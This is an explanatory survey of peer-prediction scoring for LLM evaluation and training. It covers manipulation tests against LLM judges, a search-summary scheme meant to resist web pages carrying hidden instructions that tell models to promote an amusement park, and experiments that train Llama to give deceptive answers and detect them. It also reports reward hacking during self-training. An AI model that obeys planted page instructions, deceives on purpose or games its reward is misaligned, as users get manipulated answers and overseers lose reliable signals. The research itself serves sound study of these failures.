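*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds that this difference cannot exceed the true total-variation information, whatever rule the model uses to answer. A poor scoring model therefore underestimates, on average, how much information two reports share. Because of this underestimate, an edit that makes a common origin easier to recognise can raise the score without adding any information.

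The method works with any chat service, but it needs many calls because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. Robertson and Koyejo compared about 30 reports on each item, which took 870 evaluations per item and 4.35 million in total.

Xu and colleagues proposed a finer-grained version in 2026. A model first splits the peer's report into single statements. It then says, for each statement, whether the participant's report supports it. The score is

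share of y's statements that x supports − share of y′'s statements that x supports

A review scores 0.5 if it supports six of ten statements in the matching review and one in ten statements from reviews of other papers. Stock praise such as "the paper is clearly written" largely cancels out. Splitting a report into statements loses some information, but a language model can judge a single statement more easily than it can compare two long texts.

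The table sets out the scores and what each requires from the model:

| Method | Score | Model access needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM | log P(y given x) | Token probabilities, or chat for the cruder version |
| GSPPM | log P(y given x and synopsis) | Token probabilities |
| GEM | log P(y given x) − log P(y) | Token probabilities |
| GEM-S | log P(y given x and synopsis) − log P(y given synopsis) | Token probabilities |
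| TVD-MI | same(x, y) − same(x, y′) | Chat |
| Statement-level | Share of y's statements supported − share of y′'s statements supported | Chat |

### One model, two questions

If these scores are harder to fool than verdicts, the reason could be the question asked or a better model. In August 2025, Robertson and Koyejo separated the two by using the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for both jobs. It rated how strongly two reports seemed to come from the same source, and as a judge it chose the better of the two, either with or without the source text.

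The reports came from ten datasets: two of German-to-English translation, seven of summarisation and one of peer review. GPT-4o-mini wrote almost all the reports, following about 30 instructions per dataset. Some instructions called for faithful work, and others for faithful content in an odd style, such as a poetic translation. The problematic instructions called for either minimal effort or deliberate distortion, such as changed facts or hints of a conspiracy.

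The researchers measured success by effect size and AUC (area under the curve). The effect size is the gap between the average scores of good-faith and problematic reports, in standard deviations. The AUC is the chance that a pair of good-faith reports scores higher than a pair with one good-faith and one problematic report, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | AUC, TVD-MI | AUC, judge with source | Effect size, TVD-MI | Effect size, judge with source | Effect size, judge without source |
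|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (news translation) | 0.710 | 0.559 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
| Opus Books (literary translation) | 0.703 | 0.681 | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | 0.754 | 0.572 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.753 | 0.624 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Multi-News (groups of news stories) | 0.755 | 0.545 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| BillSum (legislation) | 0.732 | 0.579 | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 |
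| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.762 | 0.626 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 0.772 | 0.541 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| XSum (very short news summaries) | 0.767 | 0.583 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| ICLR 2023 (peer review) | 0.544 | 0.492 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

TVD-MI had a higher AUC than the judge on every dataset. The gap probably exaggerates its advantage, because this AUC measures how well a score identifies pairs in which both reports are good, whereas the judge picked the better report in each pair. Effect sizes are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the judge did much better when it was given the source. It beat TVD-MI on literary translation and medical papers, and it beat a Shannon-information score based on token probabilities on nine of the ten datasets.

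Without the source, the judge was unreliable and sometimes preferred the problematic reports. On CNN/Daily Mail, its scores averaged 0.777 for summaries that hinted at an invented conspiracy and 0.117 for human-written reference summaries. Even with the source, the scores were 0.703 and 0.234. Length may explain part of the gap, since the human summaries were less than half as long as the model's faithful summaries.

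TVD-MI gave the same conspiracy summaries 0.623, just below the human references at 0.636. The summaries still contained most of the real story, so they matched other summaries of it. Measures of shared information penalise a participant for leaving facts out or changing them, but they barely penalise claims invented and added to an otherwise accurate report, even though invention is the more serious fault for many uses.

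Peer review was the hardest case for every method. GPPM had an AUC of 0.417 on it, which is worse than guessing. Robertson and Koyejo point out that a review is only about a twentieth as long as the paper, so two careful reviewers can easily discuss different things. This result is discouraging because much of this research starts from the example of peer review.

### Tampering with the reports

Robertson and Koyejo also tested four edits that don't change a report's meaning: flipping upper and lower case, imposing a standard format, adding constant padding, and inserting a fixed pattern of context markers. They used only one dataset, Reddit TIFU. The changes in score have a margin of error of ±0.05.

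| Edit | Change in TVD-MI score | AUC, TVD-MI | Change in score, judge with source | AUC, judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.772 | | 0.541 |
| Case flipping | +0.070 | 0.708 | −0.111 | 0.520 |
| Standard format | +0.077 | 0.746 | 0.000 | 0.537 |
| Padding | +0.029 | 0.760 | −0.064 | 0.535 |
| Inserted pattern | +0.113 | 0.716 | −0.338 | 0.505 |

Robertson and Koyejo stress that TVD-MI's AUC stayed above 0.70 throughout, while the judge's fell to near chance. But the judge started barely above chance, so its AUC had little room to fall. TVD-MI's effect size fell by an average of 1.48, more than the judge's, although from a much higher starting point.

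The edits raised TVD-MI's scores, which matters more for incentives. Three of the four rises exceed the margin of error, so those edits count as manipulation. None of the four raised the judge's scores. TVD-MI's scores probably rose because reports with the same format or markers look more alike, so a common source seems more plausible. Someone who only wants to rank reports may not mind if every score goes up together, but a participant who earns money or reward for a higher score has a reason to add the markers.

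The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent such rises, because TVD-MI is only an estimate. (The same paper proves a limit on how much information any estimator can certify from a finite sample, which favours total variation over Shannon information.)

### A wider test of manipulation

Xu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in August 2026, using seven datasets that covered peer review, summarisation and question answering. They first measured how well 12 information-based designs agreed with numerical human ratings, which four of the datasets had. They then put three of the best designs through 37 degradation tests, where the score should fall, and 30 manipulation tests, where it should not rise. GEM ran on Llama-3.1-8B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the answers for TVD-MI and the statement-level score. Four language models also judged each report by comparing it with a reference.

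| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings, lowest and highest | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11, 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04, 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level | 0.20, 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32, 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30, 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Verdicts, GPT-5-mini | 0.26, 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
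| Verdicts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.21, 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The Haiku rows give the clearest evidence that the effect of manipulation depends on what the model is asked. Manipulation raised Haiku's verdicts in 20 of 30 tests, but it never significantly raised the scores when Haiku only had to say whether two reports matched or whether one supported a statement. Some increases in verdicts were very large. For example, rewriting one set of student reviews in a more favourable tone raised GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by 1.74 standard deviations.

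TVD-MI's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. It missed 15 of the 37 degradations, which suggests that its scores often don't respond much to changes of any kind. Its results were also noisier than the statement-level ones, so small rises could have gone undetected. Some changes did raise its scores. When the researchers compressed answers to medical questions to a small fraction of their length, TVD-MI rose by 0.34 standard deviations. They counted this as a missed degradation because the edit removed information, but a participant who discovered it could have earned more by compressing their answers in the same way.

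The statement-level score did better, missing only three degradations, all of them surface reports. Its estimates were precise enough to make the 30 passes informative. On every dataset, though, its agreement with human ratings was still well below the best judge's.

GEM's seven failures are mostly mild. Five came from reviews of 2026 ICLR papers, where rewriting the reviews raised GEM's scores by 0.07 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet's verdicts by 0.25. In the 2024 experiments, rephrasing did not raise GEM's scores. The newer test also let the rewriting model reorganise the review, which may have made it easier to match with another review. GEM still seems to reward presentation a little, even after a model has rewritten every review in a standard style.

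The results of the two studies differ on some points. TVD-MI's scores rose under Robertson and Koyejo's edits but not under any of the 30 manipulations, perhaps because inserted markers and altered capitals affect the model differently from fluent rewriting. Peer review was the weakest area in the 2025 study, whereas in 2026 GEM agreed with human ratings better on student reviews than on summaries or medical answers. The studies used different reviews and different measures of success, so neither result settles how well these scores would work at a real conference. In both studies, the researchers were testing methods they had invented, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

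### Paying websites with visibility

A language model can also help with peer prediction without estimating probabilities or comparing whole reports. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use one to turn web pages into simple reports that an organiser can score by arithmetic. Their scheme, Truthful Text Summarization, is for search engines that answer a question by summarising several pages. The participants are the websites, which earn no money, but a site with a good score appears in the summary and so attracts readers.

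Jiang and colleagues give the example of someone asking what to do in Paris today. Three pages warn of severe weather and advise people to stay indoors. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to highlight it. An ordinary summariser might follow those instructions and recommend the park. The scheme instead scores each page before writing the summary:

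1. A model drafts a summary from all the other pages and splits it into single claims.
2. A model reads each page and records whether it supports each claim, contradicts it or says nothing about it.
3. For each claim, the page gains a point if it takes the same position as another page.
4. It loses a point if its position on a second claim matches the other page's position on a third.
5. The organiser averages these results over claims and over the other pages, drops any page below a threshold, and has a model summarise the rest.

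Steps 3 and 4 are Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 rule. Because the claims are built from the other pages, a website cannot choose the claims it is scored on. Drafting a separate summary for every page would be slow, so the organiser can instead split the pages in half at random and judge each half on claims from the other.

The expected score against one other page is

2 × P(claim is correct) × P(claim is incorrect) × c₁ × c₂ × η₁ × η₂

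where c is the share of claims on which a page takes a position. The term η is the page's chance of supporting a correct claim minus its chance of supporting an incorrect one. Suppose half the claims are correct and both pages take a position on 80% of them. The first page has done careful research and supports 90% of the correct claims and 20% of the incorrect ones, so its η is 0.7. The second page's η is 0.5. The first page then expects to score 0.112. If it also endorsed half of the claims that its research suggested were false, its η would drop to 0.35 and its score to 0.056. A page that supports every claim would score zero.

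Jiang and colleagues prove that researching the question and reporting honestly gives a page its highest expected score. This holds as long as the other pages are informative on average, even if not all of them are honest. With a limited number of claims, an honest page can still fall below the threshold by chance, or a careless one can land above it, so the guarantee about which pages appear is approximate and gets stronger as the number of claims grows.

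The proof also needs the usual assumption of independent errors, which fails when websites copy from one another. It also assumes that whether a page addresses a claim depends on the page's length or subject, so the theory doesn't cover websites that deliberately avoid claims that would embarrass them.

Jiang and colleagues presented the scheme at ICLR in 2026. In their experiments on search-style questions, it produced fluent summaries that were more accurate and more resistant to misleading pages than those from majority-style methods or methods that relied on a language model's judgement. The language model no longer decides which page is most believable, so hidden instructions have fewer ways to affect the result. But it still has to read every page to record the page's positions, and the guarantee assumes that it reads them correctly. Instructions that made it record false agreement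 between one page and the others would directly raise that page's score.

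## Can a weak model score and train stronger models by peer prediction?

Replacing GEM's 70-billion-parameter scoring model with an 8-billion-parameter one made little difference to the ranking. Qiu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied the same formula with a scoring model of only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the models it scored. They then used the scores to train a model of that larger size.

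### From forecasts to scores

In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3 and back to its starting point. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. Going around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. The person who predicts the others' answers better is probably better informed, and an organiser can identify that person without solving the puzzle.

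This only works if people answer honestly. An organiser might pay participants for predicting others and for being hard to predict, but then they could answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for answers and leave the forecasting to a separate model. They call the participant who earns the score the source, and the participant whose answer the model predicts the target:

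1. Every participant answers the question.
2. The scoring model receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer.
3. The organiser works out the log-probability that the model now gives to the target's actual answer.
4. The organiser repeats the calculation without any of the source's answers.
5. The source earns the difference, log P(target given source) − log P(target).

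The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants, and for every scoring model if there are several. One of the paper's examples is a law question about when the best evidence rule does not apply. A participant called Eve gives a nonsensical answer about a mind-reading specialist. Adding her answer to the prompt lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points.

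The algorithm in the main text also counts each participant as its own target. This is a flaw, because any answer helps to predict itself, and a long or odd answer has more to gain. With exact probabilities, the average self-score would be the entropy of the participant's reports, which measures how unpredictable they are, so a participant could raise it by adding random words. In the example, self-scores supply 24.3 of the 33.8 points earned by a participant called Grace. Leaving them out widens the winner's lead over Grace from 1.1 points to 9.5. (A model that copied the source's answer perfectly would give self-scores of around 300, so either this one copies badly or the figures are only illustrative.)

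The proofs and a second version of the algorithm, in the appendix, leave out self-scores. Qiu and colleagues say the two versions differ only in how they average probabilities, so the self-scores in the first may be a notation error. But their experiments used a variant of the first version. Anyone adopting the method should explicitly exclude self-scores, since they make up half of all comparisons when there are two participants.

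### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and scoring models share a prior over the answers participants will give, though the organiser need not know it. Honest answers from every participant, together with honest probabilities from every scoring model, then form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The second claim follows from applying the data-processing inequality twice, since neither the source nor the target can raise the information their answers share by distorting them. As with other information measures, a group that consistently swaps labels can tie with an honest one. (The paper extends the claim about payoffs to scoring models too, but the proof covers only participants, and a scoring model would earn more if everyone always gave the same answer.)

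The guarantee concerns what participants can expect before they see anyone else's answer. It does not mean that the right answer earns the most on every question. In the circle puzzle, suppose the scoring model gives a 20% chance that a participant will answer 4. The chance rises to 40% if another participant has answered 4, and falls to 15% if another has answered 3. The scores are then:

| Source's answer | Target answers 4 | Target answers 3 |
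|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.06 |

A participant who works out the right answer and shares these beliefs expects 0.10 points from saying 4 and −0.08 from saying 3. But if only 20% of the others actually answer 4, then "4" scores −0.09 on average and "3" scores −0.01, so the wrong answer scores higher even though the honest one had the higher expected score. A full solution that explained why people say 3 might do better than a bare "4", because it would help the model predict the others' answers. The gap between expected and actual scores matters for training because Qiu and colleagues build their training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question.

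Their second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and scoring models may all have different priors, provided that these are independent draws from one population. With probability at least 1 − δ, honesty is then an ε-equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of scoring models are both at least

16 × (I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one answer can shift the log-probability of another, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the log-probability of an answer. The organiser must also average the scoring models' probabilities before taking logarithms.

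The formula quickly produces large numbers. Take a question with four options, and suppose that nobody ever gives an option less than a 1% chance. I₀ and L₀ are then at most about 4.6 each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 7,500 participants and as many scoring models. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, which the paper mentions as a possible set of answers, it gives about 80,000 of each even if ε is as large as I₀ + L₀, which would allow very profitable lies. (The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would make most of these numbers larger.)

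The formula gives a sufficient number, but a much smaller number may be enough in practice. The experiments had at most 16 participants and six scoring models. A 135-million-parameter model also hardly comes from the same population as the 8-billion-parameter models it scores, and its probabilities for a 300-word answer are unlikely to be accurate. The case for weak scoring models therefore depends on the experiments rather than the theorems.

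### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and asked for free-text answers. They first damaged a Llama-3.1-8B model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To reverse the damage, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, one of which was told to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM-135M. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question, then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy, which was 50.8% before the damage.

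| Length of deceptive fine-tuning | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper's abstract describes this as recovering "most of the drop", which slightly overstates the result. Accuracy barely changed after the first 3,200 steps, so training longer on the same pairs probably would not have closed the gap.

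For comparison, the researchers also built pairs from direct ratings, using either SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Both judges restored less accuracy than peer prediction did, even though Mistral-7B is about 50 times the size of SmolLM-135M. SmolLM-135M was more useful for estimating how well one answer predicts another than for rating the answers directly.

The experiment was fairly favourable to peer prediction, though. Three of the four copies were trying to be honest, so the scoring model mainly had to notice which answer fitted badly with the rest. In a separate test, scores could favour deception once half of the participants were deceptive. The copies were apparently ordinary Llama models, in which case the damaged model was learning partly from its undamaged original. Peer prediction training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so it seems to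 have restored honest answering in the damaged one without teaching it anything new. Similarly, truth serum training did not make SmolLM3-3B more accurate when the user expressed no opinion.

Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the reward is robust to optimisation pressure, but the experiment applied rather little. They fixed the pairs before training, so the policy could not try new answers and find ones that SmolLM-135M overrated, as Zhou's policies did with their judge.

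### Why smaller scoring models did better

Qiu and colleagues also varied the size of the scoring model. In each run, the participants were all copies of one model (Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B), some told to answer honestly and others told to write false but convincing answers. Six models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters served as scoring models or as judges. The researchers used logistic regression to measure how well the scores predicted which participants were honest. A loss of 0.69 is equivalent to a coin flip, and a lower loss means better predictions.

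A judge's verdicts did worse than chance when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the gap widened, and still did well when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scoring model. SmolLM-135M predicted honesty better as a scoring model than the far larger Qwen2.5-7B did as a judge. The two methods differ partly because tiny models grade badly. SmolLM-360M's average grade was above 9 out of 10 for both honest and deceptive answers in every subject, so its grades barely distinguished them.

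The smallest scoring models did best, which is surprising. The first theorem assumes correct probabilities, and the guarantee Lu and colleagues proved gets stronger as the model's error shrinks, so theory seems to favour large models. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues compare the scoring model to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the target's answer from the question, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the source's answer, so an honest source helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, which widens the gap between their scores.

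This is plausible, but other explanations fit too. The prompt contains three earlier answers from both participants, so a capable scoring model might detect that the source tends to lie and correct for it. A lie that can be decoded does not reduce shared information, so the liar would lose less. A very small model probably does not correct for lying. It may also respond largely to shared wording, which would be common among honest copies of one model. But shared wording cannot fully explain the pattern, because the pattern also appeared when the participants came from different model families.

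Adding participants made the scores better at predicting honesty. Adding scoring models also helped. The benefit grew with their number when Qiu and colleagues gave smaller models more weight, and the results were best when weight was inversely proportional to size. They present this as support for their second theorem, but the theorem assumes equal weights, so the improvement may come more from the advantage of small models than from using more scoring models.

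Almost all the deceptive participants were prompted to lie. Models that become deceptive through training may behave differently, for example by writing wrong answers that people find convincing. Qiu and colleagues tested one such model, MisleadLM, which became deceptive through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Weak scoring models again picked it out better than stronger ones did. This evidence is more realistic, but it comes from a single model, which may differ from the other participants in style as well as honesty.

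### Honest answers and correct answers

A score that detects lying does not necessarily detect mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores tended to rise with average accuracy overall, but the strength of the link varied greatly by subject.

With Mistral-7B as the scoring model and three sizes of Llama as participants, the largest Llama tended to score highest and the smallest lowest. The researchers then compared average scores with average accuracy:

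| Subject area | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technology | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These correlations are between averages for whole subjects, so even the high ones do not show that the score can pick the correct answer to a particular question. They also arise partly because larger models tend to have both higher scores and higher accuracy.

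The juror explanation may account for the negative figure. Mistral-7B can probably answer many easy general-knowledge questions without help, so a source's correct answer adds little and receives a low score. The source can help more on harder questions in the same area, but participants get more of them wrong. If so, a low average score can mean either that a participant is unreliable or that the questions are easy. Qiu and colleagues recommend comparing participants on the same questions, which avoids this problem.

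They advise developers to choose a scoring model as they did, by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. The advice is sensible, but it brings labelled answers back into a method that is attractive because it doesn't need them. The developer also has to assume that the model that does best on checkable questions does best on the others. That assumption could easily be wrong, given how much the results vary from mathematics to the humanities.

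The method also tolerates weakness only in the scoring model. A participant earns points by helping to predict its peers' reports, so the peers must know something about the question. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) explains this limit using the data-processing inequality, which implies that two participants' reports can share no more information than one of them has about the task, and may share much less. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that a participant has no incentive to report something if it knows that nobody else knows it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one to know something, but they consider this a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

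Every participant in the training experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the result shows a weak scoring model helping to train a stronger policy whose peers were just as strong. The experiment doesn't show how to reward a model that is stronger than every available peer, which the developer of the most capable model would need to do.

Compute is a smaller obstacle. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on the full set of questions with a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 for verdicts on one participant. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, so large and varied groups would need a lot of compute.

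### Models that train one another

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, do without a separate scoring model. Three small models from different families, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, train together on mathematics problems:

1. The models answer a problem in turn, each with the earlier answers in its prompt. The last answer serves as the group's answer.
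2. Each earlier model works out how much its own answer raises the log-probability that it gives to the group's answer. This difference is its score, r.
3. The score becomes a training weight, 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), so a higher score means a smaller weight.
4. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, with the size of the update scaled by the weight. The last model trains on the group's answer at full weight.

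The order changes at random between passes through the data, so the models take turns at going last.

After five passes, average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on a set of 500 harder problems with whole-number answers, and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Feng and colleagues saw similar gains with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a 3-billion-parameter one, both improved, so the gains did not come only from a stronger model teaching a weaker one.

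The method differs considerably from peer prediction as an incentive scheme. The usual guarantees assume that participants answer independently, but here each model tries to predict a group answer that its own answer has influenced. Each model also supplies the probabilities used to calculate its own score.

A more basic puzzle is that step 4 appears to move models away from the group's answer, although Feng and colleagues describe its large updates as corrections towards that answer. The published algorithm trains an earlier model on its own answer, which makes that answer more likely. An answer with a score of −3 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of +3, so the answers that fit the group worst receive the most reinforcement. With equal weights, training on freshly sampled answers would leave a model roughly unchanged on average, because each kind of answer would be reinforced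 in proportion to how often it already occurs. The differences in weight therefore determine which way the model moves. The code may differ from the published algorithm. The gains could also come from each model's turn at going last, when it trains on an answer that it wrote with the others' work in its prompt.

The comparisons with other training methods are also hard to interpret. The models trained by peer prediction practiced on the benchmark problems, without the answers, while the models they were mainly compared with trained on 500 problems from a different collection. Familiarity with the test questions could explain some of the advantage. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and training on majority votes did not explain the gains, and they leave tests on unseen problems to future work.

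Their convergence theorem gives little reason to think that longer training would be safe, because its equations allow each model's ability and the quality of the group's signal to rise but never fall. Taken literally, the equations imply that the signal becomes perfect and that every model eventually matches it, but the measured gains levelled off within five passes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a fall in performance with a simpler signal, which rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy and the quality of the signal improved at first, but prolonged training led to reward hacking and then a sudden, complete collapse in performance.

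Later research has mostly tested related methods instead of repeating Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The truth serum training by Mytsyk and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because it recalculated the reward from new answers throughout training, but it involved no scoring model. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four language models judge 871 code-review items and combined their answers with several versions of the truth serum. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant difference. Liu points out that the models did not fit the method's assumptions, because they were not strategic and had largely the same pretraining data. Liu used the truth serum only to combine answers, but a training reward that depends on the same kind of surprise could pass the same errors on to the policy.

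## What if the participants collude or make the same mistakes?

Every form of peer prediction rewards reports that match or predict each other, but reports can do this for reasons other than the truth. Participants may agree to coordinate, or training may push them all towards the reports that earn the highest rewards, without any agreement. They may also make the same mistakes. The four models in Liu's code-review test had learned from much the same text, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Stopping participants from talking to one another prevents only explicit agreements.

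### What matching pays

The running example, with equal numbers of good and bad items, shows how much coordination can earn. These are average payments per report:

| Payment rule | Everyone honest | Everyone writes "high" | Everyone swaps "high" and "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, $1 per match | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Peer prediction (2005) | 0.537 | 0.774 | 0.525 |
| Bayesian truth serum, α = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
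| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule (2013) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

Under the 2005 rule, participants who ignore the item and write "high" earn 44% more than honest ones. Under the truth serum, they earn the same as honest ones. Under the 2013 rule, honest participants earn strictly more, but the rule needs many similar questions.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) achieves something similar with a single question and no known prior. In its Disagreement Mechanism, each participant gives an answer and a forecast of the others' answers. The mechanism rewards each person for agreeing with others, and rewards the group for differences between the forecasts of people who gave different answers.

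Honest participants who saw "high" forecast that 66% of their peers will report it, and those who saw "low" forecast 41%, a gap of 25 percentage points. If everyone flips a quarter of their answers at random, accurate forecasts are 58% and 46%, and the gap halves. If everyone writes "high", the gap disappears. Each colluder still gains by agreeing with the rest, but this reduces the group's payment. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which everyone swaps the labels. Groups whose members follow different strategies may earn slightly more, but the possible gain shrinks to zero as the group grows.

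Label swapping still works, for much the same reason as it does with many questions. An organiser who doesn't know the prior cannot tell a group that swaps labels from an honest group with different signals. Asking for forecasts as well as answers doesn't help, because participants can swap the labels in the forecasts too.

### Payments that resist a coalition

An organiser who knows the prior can do more. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, first show why simple payments are so exposed. The cheapest rule that makes honesty an equilibrium pays only when all the reports agree, which is also the easiest thing for colluders to arrange. They propose comparing each report with at least three others and paying when all but one of them match it. For the running example, a rule of this kind could look as follows, where ε is a very small payment:

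| Participant's report | No peer says "high" | One peer does | Two peers do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | ε | 0 | $1 | 0 |
| "Low" | 0 | $1 | 0 | ε |

If the others are honest, a participant who saw "high" expects to earn 33 cents by reporting it and 19 cents by lying. A participant who saw "low" expects 36 cents by reporting it and 23 cents by lying. If all four report "high", nobody earns anything, and any one of them could gain ε by switching to "low".

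The rule needs at least four participants. For honesty to be an equilibrium, "low" must pay better at some number of "high" reports among a participant's peers, and "high" must pay better at some larger number. Neither number can be zero or all of the peers, or unanimity would become attractive again. With three participants, each has only two peers, so the only number left is one, and the rule needs two different numbers.

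Swapping labels is still an equilibrium at these payments. The organiser can prevent this by raising the payment for "low" to $1.65. A participant who saw "low" then earns 38 cents by reporting it honestly, rather than 36 cents by lying, even if everyone else is swapping. But a participant who saw "high" now gains only 2 cents from honesty. To rule out swapping and make every lie cost at least $1, the organiser has to pay an average of about $13.40 per report, compared with $2.60 if swapping remains an equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings find the same trade-off in their own example. No payment can rule out swapping if half the items are good and the signals are equally accurate for good and bad ones, because swapping the labels then leaves the prior unchanged. This must be an exception to Jurca and Faltings' statement that suitable payments exist for every prior.

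Colluders who can assign different roles are harder to stop. Suppose three participants always write "high" and the fourth always writes "low". The three earn $1 each and the fourth earns ε. Jurca and Faltings respond by paying ε for unanimity instead of for dissent. The odd one out then prefers to join the others, and the unanimous group earns almost nothing. This assumes that colluders cannot compensate one another. Over many questions they could take turns at being the odd one out and average 75 cents, more than twice what honest participants earn. (Human players in the experiment with sweets rarely found the three-to-one split.)

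If participants can coordinate after seeing their signals, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better. A participant who knows what the others will report can work out which report pays more, and that report is the same whichever signal the participant saw.

Even when some participants are reliably honest, if more than half collude, no payment rule can make honesty a colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders report, because their reports can offset the honest ones. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, resisting collusion added almost nothing to the cost while fewer than a third of participants colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that.

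Copies of one model that train on their combined reward are more like a single person with several accounts. Jurca and Faltings show that payments can make honesty the most profitable choice even for someone who controls all but one of the reports, provided the remaining report is honest, though these payments can be very large. If one person controls every report, payments cannot help, because that person can submit whichever set of reports earns the most.

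### Several liars among four

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion, but they ran an experiment in which they told one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the scoring model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher.

A head count doesn't explain the result with two liars, because every copy then had exactly one peer with the same instructions. Perhaps the deceptive answers, which came from similar prompts, were easier to predict from one another than the honest answers were.

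The results were better with SmolLM-360M, which favoured the honest copies when one or two of the four were deceptive and gave mixed results when three were. Qiu and colleagues also compared each copy's score with what it would have earned if it had switched from honesty to deception or the reverse while the others stayed the same. This comparison is closer to what incentive compatibility means, and honesty did better overall in all three mixtures.

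It is tempting to credit the smaller model's size, but the two scoring models also come from different families. In a separate test, one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, across six participant models:

| Scoring model | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% to 67% of questions |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% to 81% |
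| SmolLM-360M | 54% to 80% |

Qwen2.5-7B did at least as well as SmolLM-360M, so Mistral-7B may just be a poor scoring model. The liars in these experiments wrote their answers separately. A real coalition could agree on one false story, making its members' answers much easier to predict from one another.

### Convergence without agreement

Participants in the experiment with sweets couldn't talk to each other, yet many still settled on identical claims. Training can make a single model's answers converge in a similar way. Suppose a developer rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training then reinforces the model's most common answer, even when it's wrong. For example, if the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, training reinforces the wrong answer.

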